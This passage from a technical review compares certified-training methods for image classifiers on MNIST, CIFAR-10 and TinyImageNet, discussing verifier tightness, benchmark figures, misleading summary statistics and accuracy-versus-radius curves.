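ReLUs make the problem worse at large radii. A ReLU input centred at −1 with a half-width of 2 ranges from −3 to 1, so the output ranges from 0 to 1. Doubling the input's half-width to 4 gives an output range of 0 to 3, three times as wide. Müller and colleagues proved that, on average, the output width grows faster than the input width whenever the inputs are more often negative than positive, as they tend to be in trained networks. Since each layer passes its intervals to the next, the error can grow very quickly with the radius.

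The benchmark results fit this explanation. Mao and colleagues measured tightness by replacing each ReLU network with a linear one near each image. On MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to zero. On MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tightness was much higher. The best network was not always the one with the lowest tightness, and networks with similar tightness could have quite different certified accuracies. Each comparison includes only a handful of networks, and the methods differ in other ways too, so these results support the explanation but do not prove it.

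### What a stronger verifier adds

Comparing verifiers gives more direct evidence. In the benchmark at 2/255, verifying with IBP alone certifies 54.22% of images for the IBP-trained network and 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network. A complete verifier raises these figures to 55.99% and 64.41%. MTL-IBP's advantage at this radius therefore depends entirely on a verifier much more precise than the bounds used in its training.

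A complete verifier splits the problem into cases according to the sign of each ReLU input that could be either positive or negative, so it works best when there are few such inputs. Mao and colleagues estimate that between 1.5% and 3.4% of the ReLUs in the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 have one. Müller and colleagues found 65.5% for an adversarially trained network at the same radius, though they used interval bounds, which overestimate the share. This is consistent with the benchmark's failure to certify such networks.

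At 8/255, complete verification adds much less. For the original MTL-IBP networks, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 34.64% with a quick verifier and 35.44% with a complete one, a gain of 0.8 points, compared with 11.9 at 2/255. An even better verifier wouldn't help much either. The benchmark's MTL-IBP network at 8/255 withstands attack on 36.02% of images, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.6 points above its certified accuracy.

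The best training settings also move closer to plain IBP as the radius grows. MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss far more weight at 8/255 than at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found something similar for CROWN-IBP, which did best at 8/255 when training ended almost entirely on IBP bounds but benefited from keeping more of the tighter bounds at 2/255. This shift helps explain why these methods get results similar to IBP's at large radii.

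### Recent results at small and large radii

A comparison of one network per method can be incomplete, because a method can usually trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore pooled the networks with the best trade-offs from their search across four methods and dropped any that another network beat on both clean and certified accuracy.

At 2/255, all the remaining networks came from SABR and MTL-IBP. SABR generally had the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, by a small margin. The same was true on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the remaining networks came from all four methods. IBP and CROWN-IBP were best for clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy, but the differences were modest. On MNIST at 0.3, the remaining networks came from IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, which performed so similarly that Kaulen and colleagues suspect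 a limit has been reached.

They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Published results for IBP-based methods on CIFAR-10 support this. In 2021, Shi and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 52.85% at 2/255 and 34.97% at 8/255. The highest main results in the 2026 papers discussed here are 65.08% and 35.84%, gains of 12.2 and 0.9 points.

Both figures are for AD-CERT, a method by Melis and colleagues. It starts with an adversarially trained network, the teacher, which is accurate but almost impossible to certify. A second network, the student, learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones. An IBP loss keeps the student verifiable. The table compares AD-CERT's certified accuracy with the best earlier ReLU network result that Melis and colleagues list, and with the best retuned network from Kaulen and colleagues.

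| Setting | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified | Best earlier result | Best retuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.52% (TAPS) | – |
| MNIST 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 93.95% (TAPS) | 94.00% (IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 64.60% (CC-Dist) | 64.61% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 35.52% (CC-Dist) | 35.74% (MTL-IBP) |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 27.88% (CC-Dist) | 30.67% (MTL-IBP) |

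Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the state of the art for ReLU networks in all five settings. Against the retuned networks, it leads only on CIFAR-10 and, by one test image, on MNIST at 0.1. On TinyImageNet it is 2.5 points behind. Its leads on CIFAR-10 are 0.47 and 0.10 points, and a second AD-CERT network at 8/255 in the same paper, with a certified accuracy of 35.60%, would fall behind the retuned MTL-IBP.

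CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but the student learns to match the teacher's internal features. De Palma trained each CIFAR-10 network six times with and without the teacher, which makes this one of the more reliable comparisons. At 2/255, the teacher raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.25 points. At 8/255, the change from 34.89% to 35.05% was well within the uncertainty. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points at 2/255 and 1.1 points at 8/255.

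De Palma attributes the weaker effect at 8/255 to the larger difference between teacher and student. In one pair at 2/255, the teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.23% and the student 81.55%. At 8/255, the figures were 78.16% and 55.13%. A student that must be restricted this heavily probably can't copy much of what the teacher learned.

The stall at 8/255 does not extend to every kind of network. SortNet, a Lipschitz network built for the ℓ∞ norm, has a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, 4.6 points above AD-CERT. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, 8.1 points below AD-CERT. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. SortNet's lead makes this plausible, but nobody has shown that a ReLU network could not reach 40%.

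### How a single figure can inflate or hide a gain

Authors sometimes report the relative change in verified error instead of the difference in certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues do this to show how much of the published progress on MNIST at radius 0.3 came from weak baselines. In the literature, IBP had a certified accuracy of 93.10% and the best newer method 93.62%, a gap of 0.52 percentage points, so IBP's verified error was 8.15% higher. In their own runs, the accuracies were 93.80% and 93.95%, a gap of 0.15 points, so IBP's verified error was 2.48% higher.

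They call these percentages error reductions but calculate them by dividing the difference in error by the newer method's error. Dividing by IBP's error, as is usual for a reduction, gives 7.5% and 2.4%. The next table uses the usual calculation for other results from the benchmark.

| Comparison with IBP | Gain in points | Reduction in verified error |
|---|---|---|
| TAPS, MNIST 0.1 | 0.26 | 14.9% |
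| TAPS, MNIST 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.4% |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1.12 | 2.5% |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 8.42 | 19.1% |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.2% |

Certifying 26 more digits on MNIST at 0.1 gives a relative error reduction about six times as large as certifying 112 more images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Relative error is a defensible measure because the last few errors are often the hardest to remove, but a reader who sees only "15% fewer errors" would not guess that the methods differ on so few images.

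MNIST at radius 0.1 is a poor test for comparing methods. All six networks in the benchmark certify the same 9,743 digits and all six fail to certify the same 93, which leaves only 164 of the 10,000 test digits to separate the methods. Ordinary training reaches a clean accuracy of 99.50%, so a method that certified every digit an ordinary network gets right would beat TAPS by less than one percentage point.

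Nearly equal scores can also hide real differences. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, some but not all of the six networks certify 2,526 of the 10,000 images, even though five of the networks have certified accuracies within 0.3 points of one another. (Two networks trained with the same method would also disagree on some images, so not all of this comes from the methods.)

At the larger radius, 8/255, MTL-IBP has an advantage in clean accuracy that does not show up in a table of certified accuracies. The benchmark's MTL-IBP network has a clean accuracy of 54.28%, compared with 48.51% for IBP. The retuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues show a smaller but still useful gap, with 54.18% for an MTL-IBP network and 50.98% for an IBP network at almost the same certified accuracy.

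Quoting the largest gain across several radii has the opposite effect. The AD-CERT abstract reports an improvement of up to 5.40 points over matching the teacher's features, as CC-Dist does. That gain is at 2/255, where AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images in this comparison. In the same comparison at 8/255, the gain is 1.05 points. The gain at 2/255 also depends on which CC-Dist result is the baseline. Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with AD-CERT's teacher and settings and got 59.80%, while De Palma's six runs averaged 64.43%. Against that average, the gain would be about 0.8 points. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

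### Reporting accuracy over a range of radii

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed replacing results at a single radius with plots of accuracy against the radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) drew such plots for published networks in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, using attacks rather than certificates. Among four defended CIFAR-10 networks, the adversarially trained one had the lowest error under attack at a radius of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). A network trained with Wong and Kolter's method had the third-lowest error at 1/255 (43%) and the lowest at 8/255 (73%).

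Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two sets of radii with no radius in common, there exist a dataset and two classifiers where the first classifier does better at every radius in one set and the second does better at every radius in the other. So a classifier that does better than another at both 2/255 and 8/255 may still do worse at 4/255. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real images.

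The ranking of CROWN-IBP and IBP must reverse somewhere between the two standard CIFAR-10 radii, but the exact radius is unknown. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 3.8/255 for the benchmark results and about 7/255 for the retuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues. At 5/255, the two sets of results would therefore favour different methods.

Despite these arguments, results at one or two radii have remained common. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues found at three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single radius and only five covered a wide range. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still argued that the full curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

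Plotting robust accuracy against radius takes little compute with attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, since one search per image gives a result for every radius. A verifier has to be run again at each new radius, and Mao and colleagues needed about 75 hours to certify one MTL-IBP network at 2/255 alone.

A more efficient search can reduce the computing time. Since a proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, a program can look for the largest certifiable radius from 0 to 8 grey levels by starting in the middle and halving the range each time, which takes at most four attempts per image instead of eight. Shorter time limits also help. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the set of best networks stayed the same, and the total time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. The saving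 might be smaller for a curve, because halving the range makes the verifier test the radii where each image is hardest to decide.

Training is a more serious obstacle, because a network trained for one radius may do poorly at other radii where the same method could do well. Risse and colleagues saw the curves for two networks, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, bend at about the radius used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries only just beyond that radius. A curve can reveal this, but comparing methods fairly at every radius would require tuning a separate network for each method at each radius. Kaulen and colleagues used 300 training runs per method for a single radius.

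Randomized smoothing has the same difficulty, with the noise level in place of the training radius. Mao and colleagues quote results for an adaptive form of smoothing in which a classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 8.96% at 8/255. A classifier with σ = 1.5 certifies 31.41% and 14.57% at the same radii.

A compromise that takes less compute is to publish a curve for each network already trained, and to train and tune every method at one extra radius between 2/255 and 8/255. Results at 5/255, for example, would narrow down the radius at which CROWN-IBP falls behind IBP. They would also show whether the large leads of SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255 shrink gradually or disappear at slightly larger radii.
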